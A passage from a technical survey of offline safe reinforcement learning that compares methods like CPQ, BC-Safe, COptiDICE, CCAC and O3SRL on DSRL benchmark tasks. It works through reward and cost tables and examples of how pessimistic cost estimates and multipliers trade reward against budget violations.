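BC-Safe, which clones only the runs that stayed within budget, shows what a method can achieve without any cost critic. Liu and colleagues trained both methods for 100,000 or 200,000 steps. Kim and colleagues later trained BC-Safe for a million steps, along with a method that is almost certainly CPQ. Their main text doesn't list CPQ among the baselines, but the method sits between BEAR-Lag and COptiDICE in their results, where Liu and colleagues have CPQ. It also has the same peculiarities, such as zero reward at zero cost on AntCircle and negative reward on all nine driving tasks. Each cell gives the average normalized reward, then the average normalized cost:

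| Simulator | BC-Safe, Liu and colleagues | CPQ, Liu and colleagues | BC-Safe, Kim and colleagues | CPQ (probably), Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.35 / 0.68 | 0.41 / 2.19 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.33 / 1.12 | 0.49 / 0.84 | 0.43 / 0.96 |
| MetaDrive | 0.18 / 0.58 | −0.06 / 0.06 | 0.45 / 0.18 | −0.08 / 0.03 |

The pattern held after much longer training, but the averages obscure large differences between tasks. CPQ's later average cost of 0.96 in BulletSafetyGym is within budget, but CPQ exceeded the budget on three of the eight tasks. One task, with a cost of 3.25, accounts for more than half of the total cost behind BC-Safe's first driving score.

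In experiments by Liu and colleagues, BC-Safe kept to the budget in 31 of 38 tasks and CPQ in 20. CPQ kept to the budget and earned more reward than BC-Safe in only five tasks. In seven others, it exceeded the budget and earned less reward than BC-Safe.

The worst violations came on the two CarButton tasks, where CPQ's costs averaged 9.66 and 12.51 times the budget across budgets of 20, 40 and 80. The highest-cost trajectories in those datasets cost 250 and 300, so a policy that always matched them would average only 7.3 and 8.75 times the budget. Therefore, on each task, CPQ's average cost under at least one budget was higher than the cost of any trajectory in its training data.

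Apart from the driving tasks, CPQ lost the most reward on robots with many joints. Five tasks have six or eight control inputs per step, and CPQ stayed within budget on all five but never earned more than a third of BC-Safe's reward. Poor coverage could explain this, because a log of a given size covers a smaller share of the possible actions when there are more inputs, leaving more actions for the detector to flag. But CPQ did well on two of the same robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, in Xu and colleagues' original experiments. Those experiments used logs from only two policies, and their cost was torque, which is easier to predict.

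Coverage doesn't explain every difference between tasks either. In BulletSafetyGym's CarCircle task, CPQ scored 0.71 with a cost of 0.33. In the nearly identical CarCircle1 task of SafetyGymnasium, it scored 0.02 with a cost of 2.29, although the two datasets contain similar numbers of trajectories. Liu and colleagues suspect that SafetyGymnasium's circle tasks were harder for many methods because of its longer episodes and shorter simulation steps.

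### Why the driving scores need a second explanation

*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes CPQ's performance on one driving task as "trivially safe" because it collects almost no reward. But the policy may not be safe. The car incurs a cost for collisions, speeding and leaving the road. If leaving the road ends the episode, a car that drives off immediately also has a low total cost and almost no reward, so the scores can't distinguish it from a parked car.

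The driving data do contain better behaviour. Koirala and colleagues first learn a low-cost policy, then look for reward among the actions that policy is likely to take. On the same nine tasks, their method reached a reward of 0.72 with a cost of 0.29.

CPQ's raised cost estimates may not explain the difference, because BEAR-Lag, which doesn't raise them, earned a reward of only 0.02 in Liu and colleagues' experiments. BCQ-Lag, which makes only small changes to cloned actions, earned 0.54, but its cost was twice the budget. CPQ and BEAR-Lag both let the policy propose its own actions and use learned critics to choose among them. The driving logs may be too sparse for that, with 1,000 trajectories per task and 261 numbers describing each state. Errors in the reward critic could then lead the policy to choose poor actions even if the cost critic were accurate.

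### How a safe action loses to one with a third of its reward

CPQ's equations do provide a way for pessimism alone to lose reward. Take a delivery robot with a budget of 10 that chooses once, at the start of a run, between its usual route and a shortcut that few logged runs took. The detector flags the shortcut, which adds a direct penalty of 1 to its estimated cost. Both routes lead to a state where the policy takes a flagged action 5% of the time, with the same penalty each time. At γ = 0.99, these later penalties add 4.95 to the estimate for either route:

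| Route | Reward | True cost | Direct penalty | Later penalties | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 90 | 6 | 1 | 4.95 | 11.95 |
| Usual route | 30 | 4 | 0 | 4.95 | 8.95 |

The total inflation of 5.95 puts the shortcut's estimated cost over the budget, so CPQ's filter rejects it and the robot takes the usual route, which earns a third as much reward. The direct penalty alone would have left the shortcut's estimate at 7.

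Both routes pass the filter while the penalty is below 0.67, and only the usual route passes between 0.67 and 1.21. Above 1.21 neither passes, and the filter gives both a score of zero, so the scores no longer distinguish them. CPQ's automatic tuning aims for an average estimate among flagged actions of 1.5 times the budget, which is 15 here. Raising the shortcut's estimate to 15 requires a penalty of 1.51, which also raises the usual route's estimate to 11.5, above the budget of 10.

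Methods that put a pessimistic cost estimate into a Lagrangian objective can lose the same reward through the multiplier λ. At a penalty of 1.51, both routes appear to exceed the budget, so λ rises with every update. Once λ passes about 17, the shortcut's extra reward of 60 no longer outweighs its extra estimated cost of 3.5, and the robot switches to the usual route. That route's estimated cost of 11.5 is still over the budget of 10, so λ continues to rise. If standing still earned nothing and had an estimated cost of 10.5, the robot would stand still once λ passed 30. Even that estimate would exceed the budget, so λ would never stop rising. CPQ avoids this particular problem because it doesn't use λ to choose actions.

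### Logs with few violations

CPQ can do worse than simple copying even when nearly every logged run kept to the budget, which seems like the easiest case because copying is already safe. BulletSafetyGym's CarRun dataset comes close to this case, since its highest trajectory cost was 40, equal to the loosest of the three budgets. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, cloning the whole dataset gave a reward of 0.97 and a cost of 0.33, while CPQ gave a reward of 0.95 and a cost of 1.79.

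This may be because the cost critic had few high-cost examples from which to learn where cost begins. The result isn't stable, however. A run by Kim and colleagues, probably of CPQ, stayed within budget on the same task, with a cost of 0.41. In Koirala and colleagues' training curves, CPQ's cost on CarRun rose near the end. The spread of inflation to ordinary actions should instead push cost down, since it builds up over time and makes the filter stricter.

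A low-cost run can also reflect luck instead of careful behaviour. In the goal, button and push tasks of SafetyGymnasium, the starting layout is random, and Liu and colleagues point out that the datasets contain high-reward, low-cost runs in which the robot happened to have a clear path. For example, a policy that drives straight to the goal might have a cost of 0 in half of the layouts and 60 in the other half. With a budget of 20, BC-Safe keeps only the runs with a cost of 0, and a critic trained on the same runs would have no examples of nonzero cost. If the clone still drives straight ahead when something is in the way, its average cost is 30.

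### When no sample has a cost

COptiDICE and CPQ respond in opposite ways to a log without any cost. COptiDICE's upper bound is the highest weighted average cost over all plausible reweightings p̃ of the logged samples. If C(s,a) is zero in every sample, then for any p̃ and any weights w:

E_p̃[w(s,a) · C(s,a)] = E_p̃[w(s,a) · 0] = 0

A larger ε lets p̃ move further from the log, but this makes no difference here because the log contains no costly samples to move towards. The loss that Lee and colleagues minimise in practice gives the same result. When all costs are zero and the multipliers χ are set to zero, only the term τε remains, and it shrinks to zero as τ does.

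A bound of zero is always below a positive budget, so λ falls to zero and COptiDICE maximises reward with only the divergence penalty to restrain it. This is harmless if the logged actions are free of cost, but a short log can miss a rare cost. Suppose a robot's log contains 50 vigorous strides, each with a 4% chance of a collision that costs 1, and the budget is 0.02 per step. The log has a 13% chance of containing no collision. If it contains none, a policy that always takes vigorous strides would have an upper bound of 0 and a true cost of 0.04, twice the budget. An ordinary 95% confidence limit for zero collisions in 50 independent trials is 0.058, which would rule the policy out.

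CPQ's penalty doesn't depend on the recorded costs. If the detector flags the vigorous stride, the automatic tuning raises the stride's estimated cost towards 1.5 times the budget, even though the log contains no collision. Rejecting the stride is the right decision in this example, but CPQ would be just as likely to reject a harmless unfamiliar stride.

It may reject the familiar strides as well. Take a state that always returns to itself, where all true costs are zero and the policy takes a flagged action with probability p. At γ = 0.99, a direct penalty of b raises the flagged estimate by b(1 + 99p) and the ordinary one by 99pb. If the tuning brings the flagged estimate to 1.5 times the budget l, the ordinary estimate becomes

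1.5 · l · 99p / (1 + 99p)

This exceeds l when p is above about 2%. With the discount factor of 0.995 used by Xu and colleagues, the threshold is about 1%. In this simple case, CPQ can therefore reject every action in a log that contains no cost, until the policy stops taking flagged actions.

### Logs that mostly exceed the budget

When most logged runs broke the budget, careful actions are rare in the data, so a penalty on rare actions raises their estimated cost. CPQ's direct penalty on an action that its detector always selects is α/2 divided by the action's share of the logged actions in that state. Suppose α is 3, the budget is 30, and the careful action's true cost is 20. If the careful action makes up 90% of the data, its penalty is 1.7 and its estimate is 21.7. If it makes up 10%, its penalty is 15 and its estimate is 35, before any inflation from later steps. With the larger penalty,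 the careful action fails the filter along with the reckless actions, whose true costs already exceed the budget, so the robot has no permitted action.

This depends on the detector flagging the careful action. With the threshold at the 75th percentile, a quarter of the log lies above it, so careful actions that make up 10% or 20% of the log could all be flagged. Whether they are depends on how the detector's network encodes them, because a rare action can still have a typical encoding.

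COptiDICE doesn't flag anything, but it has to estimate a careful policy's cost from a small part of the log. If careful actions make up 10% of the data, each needs a weight of about 10, and 1,000 logged steps provide only as much information as 100 steps from the new policy would. If we ignore the flow constraint and assume a cost of 1 on 5% of the careful steps, COptiDICE's margin and the standard error are both about three times as large as they would be if careful actions made up 90% of the data. In this example, then, the upper bound adjusts for the lack of safe data. But on the simulated walker of Lee and colleagues, cost still rose as the share of safe trajectories fell.

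When coverage is poor, BC-Safe has too few safe runs to copy, and Koirala and colleagues name its need for enough safe data as one of its main limitations. Kim and colleagues (2025) provide a rough test of this. They evaluated cloned policies under tighter budgets, which leave fewer safe runs to copy, but used a diffusion model instead of an ordinary policy network. With a budget of 5 in BulletSafetyGym, the clone of the safe runs had an average cost of 1.70 times the budget, and 6.04 times on AntCircle. On the driving tasks its cost was 0.00 with a reward of 0.36, so enough safe runs seem to have remained there. The change of network makes these figures hard to compare with the earlier ones for BC-Safe.

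### Logs with nothing near the budget

A log can contain many safe runs and many violations but no data on behaviour that would use the full budget. Suppose a robot has a cost budget of 20, and its logged runs cost 5 at 1 metre per second and 85 at 3 metres per second. A cost critic that interpolates linearly predicts a cost of 17 at 1.3 metres per second, so that speed appears acceptable.

The true cost depends on the speed limit above which the robot incurs the extra cost. If the limit is 2 metres per second, running at 1.3 costs 5 and the critic's estimate is too high. If the limit is 1.2, running at 1.3 may cost 85. The log would be the same under either limit. A detector that flags the intermediate speed prevents the higher cost, but it also confines the robot to the slow runs, which leave three quarters of the budget unused.

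COptiDICE can avoid intermediate speeds by mixing the recorded ones. If 18.75% of the runs are fast and the rest are slow, the average cost is exactly 20, which satisfies the constraint as CMDPs define it. However, almost one run in five costs more than four times the budget.

The distance of the violations from the budget also affects COptiDICE's margin. Here are two logs with the same average cost, for a policy that copies the data. Each run counts as one sample, without the flow constraint:

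| Log | Average cost | Upper bound at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the runs cost 10 and half cost 20 | 15 | 16.6 |
| One run in eight costs 85 and the rest cost 5 | 15 | 24.2 |

Under a budget of 20, only the first policy passes. The second policy's wider margin is reasonable, since a few missing or extra violations change its average much more. But a designer who chose ε using data like the first log would find the method far more conservative on data like the second.

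The published experiments provide little evidence about such gaps. In the 10,000 random problems of Lee and colleagues, the data policies' average costs were close to the budget. The logs of Xu and colleagues, half safe and half unsafe, are more relevant, but torque rises smoothly with the strength of the action, so interpolation is much safer than it is for a speed limit.

### Tests with trajectories removed or relabelled

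Liu and colleagues changed the DSRL datasets in three ways, averaged the results over the BulletSafetyGym and SafetyGymnasium tasks, and presented them mainly as plots.

One experiment varied the percentage of trajectories kept in the dataset. Most methods incurred less cost as the amount of data increased, and the safety of CPQ and BCQ-Lag depended noticeably on dataset size. CDT, a transformer that generates actions to match a requested reward and cost, was robust to sparse data.

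CPQ's pessimism does not seem to have compensated for the missing data, since the smaller log did not mainly reduce its reward. Its percentile threshold may explain why. The threshold flags the same share of logged pairs however many there are, but sampling error roughly doubles when only a quarter of them remain. The cost critic's errors therefore grow on actions that the detector classifies as familiar, while the detector's standard for familiarity stays the same.

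The second change removed whole regions of the data:

- The "tempting" datasets lack the high-reward trajectories in the lower half of the cost range, so high reward almost always comes with high cost. In BulletSafetyGym, training on them usually led to high reward and high cost.
- The "low-reward" datasets lack the high-reward trajectories in the upper half of the cost range. Training on them tended to reduce cost.

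Removing a violation from the data can therefore make a policy safer, because the policy no longer learns to imitate it. This suggests that more coverage is not always better. A cost critic needs high-cost examples to learn what to avoid, but the most rewarding of them also lead the policy to high cost. Both datasets still contain safe runs and violations, so they don't show what happens when either kind is missing entirely.

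In the third experiment, Liu and colleagues falsely labelled 1%, 5% or 10% of the high-cost trajectories as having low cost and high reward. On the SafetyGymnasium tasks, CPQ's reward fell substantially and its cost rose. CPQ's detector does not protect against false labels because its only inputs are states and actions. If a mislabelled trajectory resembles others in the data, the detector classifies it as familiar, and the cost critic is trained on its false cost.

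### Which explanations have experimental support

The experiments with thinned and relabelled data are direct tests, since Liu and colleagues changed one property of the dataset and measured the resulting policies. Most explanations for over-conservatism have weaker support:

| Proposed cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The detector flags safe, familiar actions | Xu and colleagues observed costs below the limit and found that a stricter threshold did worse, but they report no rate of false alarms |
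| Inflation spreads to ordinary actions | Follows from the critic's equation; the published CPQ results don't compare its estimates with true costs |
| The filter rejects every action in a state | Follows from the definition of the filter; the results don't include how often it happens |
| Inflated estimates keep λ rising | Xu and colleagues found that a Lagrangian objective worked poorly with their critic, without reporting λ |
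| COptiDICE's bound ignores costs missing from the log | Follows from the definition of the bound; the effect on a trained policy is untested |

Liu and colleagues attribute the erratic scores of the critic-based methods to errors in estimated cost, with underestimates leading to risky policies and overestimates to overly cautious ones. This explanation fits the results, but they infer it from the policies' scores and don't measure the critics' errors.

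Running the trained CPQ policy in a simulator could settle whether inflated cost estimates explain the lost reward on the driving tasks. The test would record what share of the policy's proposed actions pass the filter and compare the cost estimates for ordinary actions with the costs that follow. If almost no actions pass and the estimates are far too high, inflation is the likely cause. If most actions pass and the car still earns no reward, the reward critic is probably at fault, and a less pessimistic cost estimate would not recover the reward.

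## Ways to keep the budget with less pessimism

A method can safely use a smaller cost margin only if its cost estimates are more accurate. Several recent methods therefore each try to remove a source of error, by keeping unseen actions out of the critic's training, conditioning the policy on the budget, dropping the separate cost evaluation, or training the cost critic on better labels.

### Training critics only on logged actions

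In CPQ's Bellman targets, the next action comes from the policy, and the log may not contain it. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), never queries the critic about such an action during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides it into three parts:

1. A value network V(s) learns, from logged actions alone, the value of a better-than-average action in state s.
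2. The critic Qr(s,a) moves towards r + γV(s′).
3. The policy imitates the logged actions, giving more weight to those whose Qr exceeds V.

The first part uses expectile regression, which minimises

E[|τ − 1(u < 0)| · u²], where u = Qr(s,a) − V(s)

The expectile loss is a squared error that is weighted by τ for actions worth more than the state value V and by 1 − τ for actions worth less. Suppose a state's log contains a gentle stride worth 10 and a vigorous one worth 20, equally often. With τ = 0.5, the two errors count equally and V is the average, 15. With τ = 0.9, V solves 0.9 × (20 − V) = 0.1 × (V − 10), which gives 19, and with τ = 0.99 it is 19.9. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best logged action, so the method improves on the data without evaluating the critic on actions outside it.

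### A cost value that follows the same policy

At τ = 0.9, V = 19 is also the average value of a policy that takes the vigorous stride 90% of the time. The regression weights imply this policy, although nobody trains it. A cost critic has to predict the cost of the same policy.

*FAWAC* (2024) extends IQL to constraints with separate cost networks, in which Qc(s,a) moves towards c + γVc(s′). The accuracy of such a critic depends on how Vc averages the costs of the logged actions. Here are three possible averages for the two strides, first with the vigorous stride as the more costly one and then with the costs swapped:

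| Costs of the gentle and the vigorous stride | Plain average | Upper expectile of cost, τ = 0.9 | Average under the implicit policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 12 | 8.0 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| 12 and 4 | 8.0 | 11.2 | 4.8 |

The plain average is wrong in both rows. The upper expectile is a pessimistic estimate, and in the second row it is more than twice the cost of the policy implicit in the reward critic.

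*C2IQL* (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2025) uses the average in the last column. Its basic algorithm, constrained implicit Q-learning (CIQL), extends the implicit reward update to constrained problems and then estimates cost values under the same implicit policy. The weights must also account for cost, because in the first row a policy that prefers the vigorous stride costs 11.2 and would break a budget of 10. If the regression ranked the strides by Qr − 2Qc, for example, the gentle one would score 2 and the vigorous one −4. The implicit policy would then take the gentle stride 90% of the time, at a cost of 4.8.

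The deployed policy can still differ from the implicit one. *AlignIQL* (He, Shen and Wang, 2024) points out that it is unclear how to recover the implicit policy from the learned critic. The usual substitute is weighted imitation, with weights such as exp((Qr − V)/β). In the first row, where V = 19, setting β = 10 produces a policy that takes the vigorous stride 73% of the time and has a cost of 9.8. With β = 1, the policy almost always takes that stride and has a cost of 12. The cost critic predicts 11.2 in both cases.

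Liu, Li and Zhang write that their research "completely" addresses the out-of-distribution problem. That may be true of critic training, but noisy cost estimates for logged actions are still subject to the winner's curse.

### From discounted costs back to the real budget

C2IQL adds a budget input and a cost reconstruction model to CIQL. The budget input lets a single policy work with several thresholds. The reconstruction model converts the critic's discounted predictions into the undiscounted totals that benchmarks and most real budgets use.

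In their tests of CORSDICE, Kim and colleagues bridged the same gap by assuming that cost accrues evenly over an episode. A learned model can do better if the state indicates when costs usually occur. But at γ = 0.99, a predicted discounted cost of 0.47 could come from ten collisions in a row starting at step 300, or from an average of about half a collision right away. The model therefore presumably has to learn the usual timing from the logged data, and its estimates could be wrong for a policy that incurs costs at different times.

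On the DSRL benchmark, Liu, Li and Zhang report higher rewards than their baselines while meeting the constraint at different thresholds.

### Using a diffusion model to stay near the data

Another way to keep the cost critic on familiar actions is to let the policy propose its own actions but pull them towards those in the dataset. Guo and colleagues first train a diffusion model to imitate the behaviour policy. They then use the model's score, the gradient of the log-density of actions in the dataset, to regularize a simpler policy.

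If the logged torques in a state are normally distributed around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the score is −5 at a torque of 0.35 and −20 at 0.5. The pull back towards the data therefore grows as the proposed torque gets further from the logged average. The robot runs only the simpler policy, so it avoids the slow denoising steps. Another component adjusts the reward and cost gradients when they conflict.

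This reduces the critic's extrapolation but, like COptiDICE's divergence penalty, can pull the policy towards unsafe logged actions. Guo and colleagues also keep a pessimistic cost critic, so the diffusion model only supplements the margin.

### Giving the budget to the policy and the critics

CPQ must be retrained for each new budget. *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* introduces CCAC, which makes the remaining budget κ an input to the policy and both critics. In the training data, κ at each step is the cost incurred from that step to the end of the run. A run with a total cost of 12 starts with κ = 12, and κ falls by 1 at each step that violates the constraint. At deployment, the user sets the initial κ and the robot subtracts costs as they occur. Unlike CPQ's policy, CCAC's policy can become more cautious after incurring high costs early in a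 run.

CCAC also gives "out-of-distribution" an unusual meaning. It applies the term to any state-action pair that would lead the robot to exceed the given budget, even if the pair is common in the log. Training runs as follows:

1. Fit a conditional variational autoencoder to logged states, actions and remaining budgets, so that it can generate new state-action pairs for a given κ.
2. Train a classifier to recognise pairs that exceed a budget. For each logged pair, draw another budget from the dataset and label the pair as over budget if its own κ is higher.
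3. Generate pairs and keep those to which the classifier assigns a probability above 0.5 of being over budget.
4. Train the cost critic on the usual Bellman error, with the added requirement that its average prediction for the kept pairs is at least a chosen threshold.
5. Train the policy to maximise Qr while Qc stays within κ, using a multiplier that is itself a function of κ.

Step 4 applies CPQ's penalty to a different set of flagged state-action pairs. CPQ raises costs only in logged states, whereas CCAC also generates states, so it can penalize states that aren't in the log. The theorem behind this step is also CPQ's. It makes the same assumption that flagged pairs have support in the data and gives the same lower bound on the penalty weight, which can be far too small.

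The generator produces pairs that resemble the log, so it may never produce an action far from the logged ones, and the estimated cost of that action is then whatever the network extrapolates. The labels can also mark harmless steps as unsafe. If 70% of the runs through a junction later exceeded the budget, the classifier learns a probability of about 0.7 for a harmless turn there, and the penalty raises the turn's estimated cost, even though a careful policy could make the same turn and stay within budget.

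CCAC applies no pessimism to its reward critic. The CCAC paper argues that raising the cost estimates already keeps the policy near the data. In its supporting test on five tasks, replacing the reward critic's update with IQL changed average reward from 0.91 to 0.90 and average cost from 0.47 to 0.43. If unseen actions had badly inflated the reward estimates, IQL should have made a larger difference.

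### Does CCAC generalise to new budgets?

To test this, the CCAC paper removed every trajectory with a cost below 10 from six running and circling tasks, and below 20 from three velocity tasks. It then evaluated policies at half those values. Rewards in this table use a scale based only on trajectories within the budget, so they can't be compared with DSRL scores elsewhere:

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks within budget, of 9 |
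|---|---|---|---|
| CCAC | 0.85 | 0.25 | 9 |
| FISOR | 0.44 | 0.22 | 9 |
| CDT | 0.91 | 2.41 | 0 |
| COptiDICE | 0.80 | 8.07 | 2 |
| CPQ | 0.63 | 13.81 | 3 |

CCAC earned almost twice FISOR's reward at a similar cost. Unlike CPQ and COptiDICE, CCAC wasn't given the evaluation budget during training. In another test, the budget doubled halfway through each run, although remaining budgets only fall in the training data. CCAC adapted to this change too without exceeding the limit.

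However, CCAC's networks have already trained on budgets around 5, in the later parts of logged runs. A run with a total cost of 12, for example, passes through remaining budgets of 11, 10 and so on, possibly down to 0. The first test is new only in combining a low budget with a starting state. On a circular track, early and late states look much alike, which makes that combination easy to interpolate. A delivery route where the robot never returns to its starting area would be a harder test.

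The good results also depend on who ran the method. Chemingui and colleagues later trained CCAC with its published code on complete datasets and the same budget of 5. The two papers scale reward differently, but their costs are comparable:

| Task | Cost in the CCAC paper | Cost in the later run |
|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| CarRun | 0.19 | 24.57 |
| BallCircle | 0.00 | 10.19 |
| CarCircle | 0.73 | 1.61 |
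| DroneCircle | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| AntCircle | 0.55 | 0.02 |

The BallCircle figure seems to come from a single failed run. Its standard deviation over three training runs is 17.65, which is √3 times the mean. This is the largest ratio possible for three non-negative numbers, and it occurs only when two of them are zero. Two runs therefore had practically no cost, and the third had about 30 times the budget.

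On CarRun, CCAC's normalized reward was 1.82, far above that of any logged trajectory. The policy had evidently moved outside the data despite the raised costs. Chemingui and colleagues were comparing CCAC with their own method and may have tuned CCAC less carefully. But a designer with only logged data could not tune it much better, and would not find out which training run had failed until deployment.

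CCAC's cost depends somewhat on the amount of data, even in its own paper's results. When it was trained on a quarter of the trajectories, its average cost over six tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.66, and its cost on CarCircle was 1.10, slightly over the budget.

Other methods also handle several budgets after one round of training. In *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (CAPS), Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024) train several policies with different trade-offs and switch between them according to the budget. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one sequence model for several thresholds and automatically adapts the weight of the cost penalty.

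### Replacing cost evaluation with a bandit

Le and colleagues' original game between a policy player and a multiplier player needed repeated off-policy evaluations of cost. By the count of Chemingui and colleagues, each round takes four evaluations and two runs of offline reinforcement learning. Their own version, O3SRL, needs one run of offline reinforcement learning per round and no separate evaluation. It starts from the same minimax problem:

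minimise over λ ≥ 0, maximise over D:  E[R(π)] − λ(E[C(π)] − κ)

Here D is a probability distribution over policies, π is a policy drawn from it, and κ is the budget for the whole run. For a fixed λ, the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with a new reward:

r′ = r − λ(c − (1 − γ)κ)

The constant (1 − γ)κ adds up to κ over a discounted run, so any offline algorithm can solve the inner problem after recalculating the rewards in the log.

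In the idealised algorithm, each round solves this problem for the current λ and then updates λ with a no-regret rule, one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed λ in hindsight. After T rounds the algorithm returns the average of all its policies. Chemingui and colleagues prove that neither side can then gain more than

ε = ε_RL + R_T/T

by deviating, where ε_RL is the error of the offline algorithm and R_T is the total regret.

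This is a guarantee about the game, and what it implies for the budget depends on C, the highest λ allowed. Applying the two inequalities that define the equilibrium, first with λ = C and then with the best safe policy, gives

excess cost ≤ (extra reward over the best safe policy + 2ε) / C

If C is too low, breaking the budget pays. In the earlier two-stride example, the vigorous stride earns 1 more reward for 0.4 more cost, so only a price above 2.5 deters it. With C = 2, the robot would always take the vigorous stride. The experiments show the same effect. Each cell gives reward, then cost, under a budget of 5:

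| Highest λ | BallCircle | CarCircle | DroneCircle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 / 7.20 | 0.75 / 8.07 | 0.79 / 13.32 |
| 5 | 0.62 / 0.06 | 0.66 / 0.11 | 0.49 / 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.58 / 0.01 | 0.57 / 0.00 | 0.37 / 0.00 |

Chemingui and colleagues use C = 5. As with COptiDICE's α, comparing such values requires a simulator.

### How the bandit chooses λ

Updating λ over a continuous range would require a cost evaluation in every round. O3SRL instead restricts λ to a few values (five in the main experiments) and treats them as the arms of a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which an algorithm learns which option is best by trying them. The EXP3 algorithm keeps a probability for each arm and adjusts it using the estimated value of the policy under r′. The λ player minimises this value, so arms that lead to a low value become more likely.

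Suppose γ = 0.99, the discounted budget is 5 and the policy earns a reward of 0.5 per step. The budget allows a cost of 0.05 per step. If the policy's cost is 0.1 per step, its value is 50 at λ = 0 and 25 at λ = 5, so the bandit shifts towards λ = 5. If its cost is 0.01 per step, its value is 50 at λ = 0 and 70 at λ = 5, so the bandit shifts towards λ = 0.

This removes the separate evaluation procedure, but the bandit still relies on an estimated value. If the true cost is 0.1 and the critic estimates 0.04, the value at λ = 5 appears to be 55, and the bandit lowers λ even though the policy is over budget. Wu and colleagues described the same failure for ordinary multipliers.

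O3SRL gets some protection from its underlying offline algorithm, which in the main experiments is TD3+BC. This algorithm adds an imitation term to TD3, a standard actor-critic method, to keep the policy near the data. TD3 also uses the lower prediction of two critics, which is harmful when cost has its own critic. In O3SRL, however, both critics predict reward minus weighted cost, so using the lower prediction is pessimistic about both reward and cost. O3SRL therefore still uses mild pessimism, but it doesn't need a detector or a target for unseen actions.

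The bandit has its own guarantee, with additional error terms that shrink as the numbers of rounds and arms grow. The constants in the proof make the guarantee uninformative for the experiments. With γ = 0.99 and five arms, the term for the gaps between arms is 100/5 = 20, while the rescaled rewards add up to at most 90.

### The shortcuts in the tested version

The algorithm that Chemingui and colleagues tested differs from the analysed one in two ways. It takes only ten gradient steps between updates of λ instead of training to convergence, and it returns the last policy instead of the average of all policies.

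The second shortcut gives up an important part of the guarantee. In the two-stride example, training might alternate between a policy that is always gentle and one that is always vigorous. If 75% of the policies are gentle, their average cost is exactly the budget of 0.2, but the last policy might be the vigorous one. Small updates presumably make such jumps less likely, because the policy can't change much before λ does. In practice, with 100 steps between updates, the cost rose from 0.23 to 4.87 times the budget on DroneCircle and from 0.68 to 3.72 times on DroneRun.

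The spacing of the arms also affects cost and reward. The main experiments place arms more densely at low prices and increase that density as the budget grows. With evenly spaced arms, DroneRun exceeded the budget of 5, with a normalized cost of 1.95. Under a budget of 40, the denser spacing raised the reward on DroneCircle from 0.45 to 0.65 and kept the cost within the limit.

### Results with a budget of 5

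Most of the DSRL results so far used budgets of 10 to 80. Chemingui and colleagues tested nine methods on the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks with a budget of 5. The table gives averages over those tasks for eight of the methods:

| Method | Tasks within budget, of 8 | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| O3SRL | 8 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| CAPS | 6 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| FISOR | 6 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| CPQ | 5 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
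| CCAC | 4 | 0.59 | 6.59 |
| CDT | 2 | 0.61 | 2.07 |
| BC-Safe | 1 | 0.46 | 2.03 |
| COptiDICE | 1 | 0.55 | 8.80 |

BC-Safe, a strong baseline under looser budgets, stayed within this budget only on CarRun, probably because so few logged runs had a cost of 5 or less. O3SRL was more reliable than CPQ and earned more reward on average. CPQ still did better on CarCircle, with a reward of 0.71 and zero cost, compared with a reward of 0.66 and a cost of 0.11 for O3SRL.

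O3SRL stays within budget on all eight tasks when its cost is averaged over training runs. On DroneRun, its mean cost of 0.68 has a standard deviation of 1.18, again √3 times the mean, so one of the three policies must have had a cost of about twice the budget and the other two almost none. With six training runs, the mean was 0.74 and the standard deviation 0.67.

In a comparison with fixed cost penalties on DroneCircle, the second-highest penalty gave a reward of 0.47 and no cost, almost the same as O3SRL's reward of 0.49 and cost of 0.23. The next lower penalty exceeded the budget, with a cost of 2.47. The bandit is useful there mainly because it finds a suitable penalty without test runs. Under a budget of 40, O3SRL also earned more reward than the best safe fixed penalty, 0.65 against 0.52.

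Chemingui and colleagues also tested seven SafetyGymnasium tasks with a budget of 10. O3SRL met the budget in six and exceeded it on PointCircle1, where its cost was 1.31 times the budget. CAPS met it in five tasks, and FISOR and CCAC in four each. The seven tasks include no goal, button or push tasks, and CPQ had its worst violations on button tasks.

### Spreading one violation label over a whole run

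All of these methods assume that the log records a cost for every step, but logs often contain much less, for example only the moment when a supervisor stopped the machine. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse et al., 2026) addresses this case. In its data, each unsafe run ends at the first violation, which has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0. A cost critic trained on one nonzero cost per failed run learns little about the steps that led to the violation.

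Their method, RCI, trains a sequence model to predict the cost Ĉ of a whole run from its first t steps. The new cost of a step is the change in that prediction:

c̃ₜ = Ĉ(first t steps) − Ĉ(first t − 1 steps)

At the last step, RCI adds the difference between the true label and the model's final prediction. Suppose a car closes in on a truck and the predictions are 0.05, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.85 before the run ends in a violation. The new costs are 0.05, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.45. The correction of 0.15 raises the last cost to 0.60 and the total to 1, which matches the original label.

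The total cost is correct however poor the predictions are, because the intermediate terms cancel. Gelo and colleagues conclude that every policy has the same expected cost as before, so the best safe policy doesn't change. Only the timing of the costs changes, which gives the critic a signal to learn from at every step.

The result holds for undiscounted totals, although the paper defines cost with a discount factor. At γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at step 50 has a discounted value of 0.61. Moving half of that cost to step 25 raises the value to 0.69, so the same budget becomes stricter, which errs on the safe side but changes the problem being solved.

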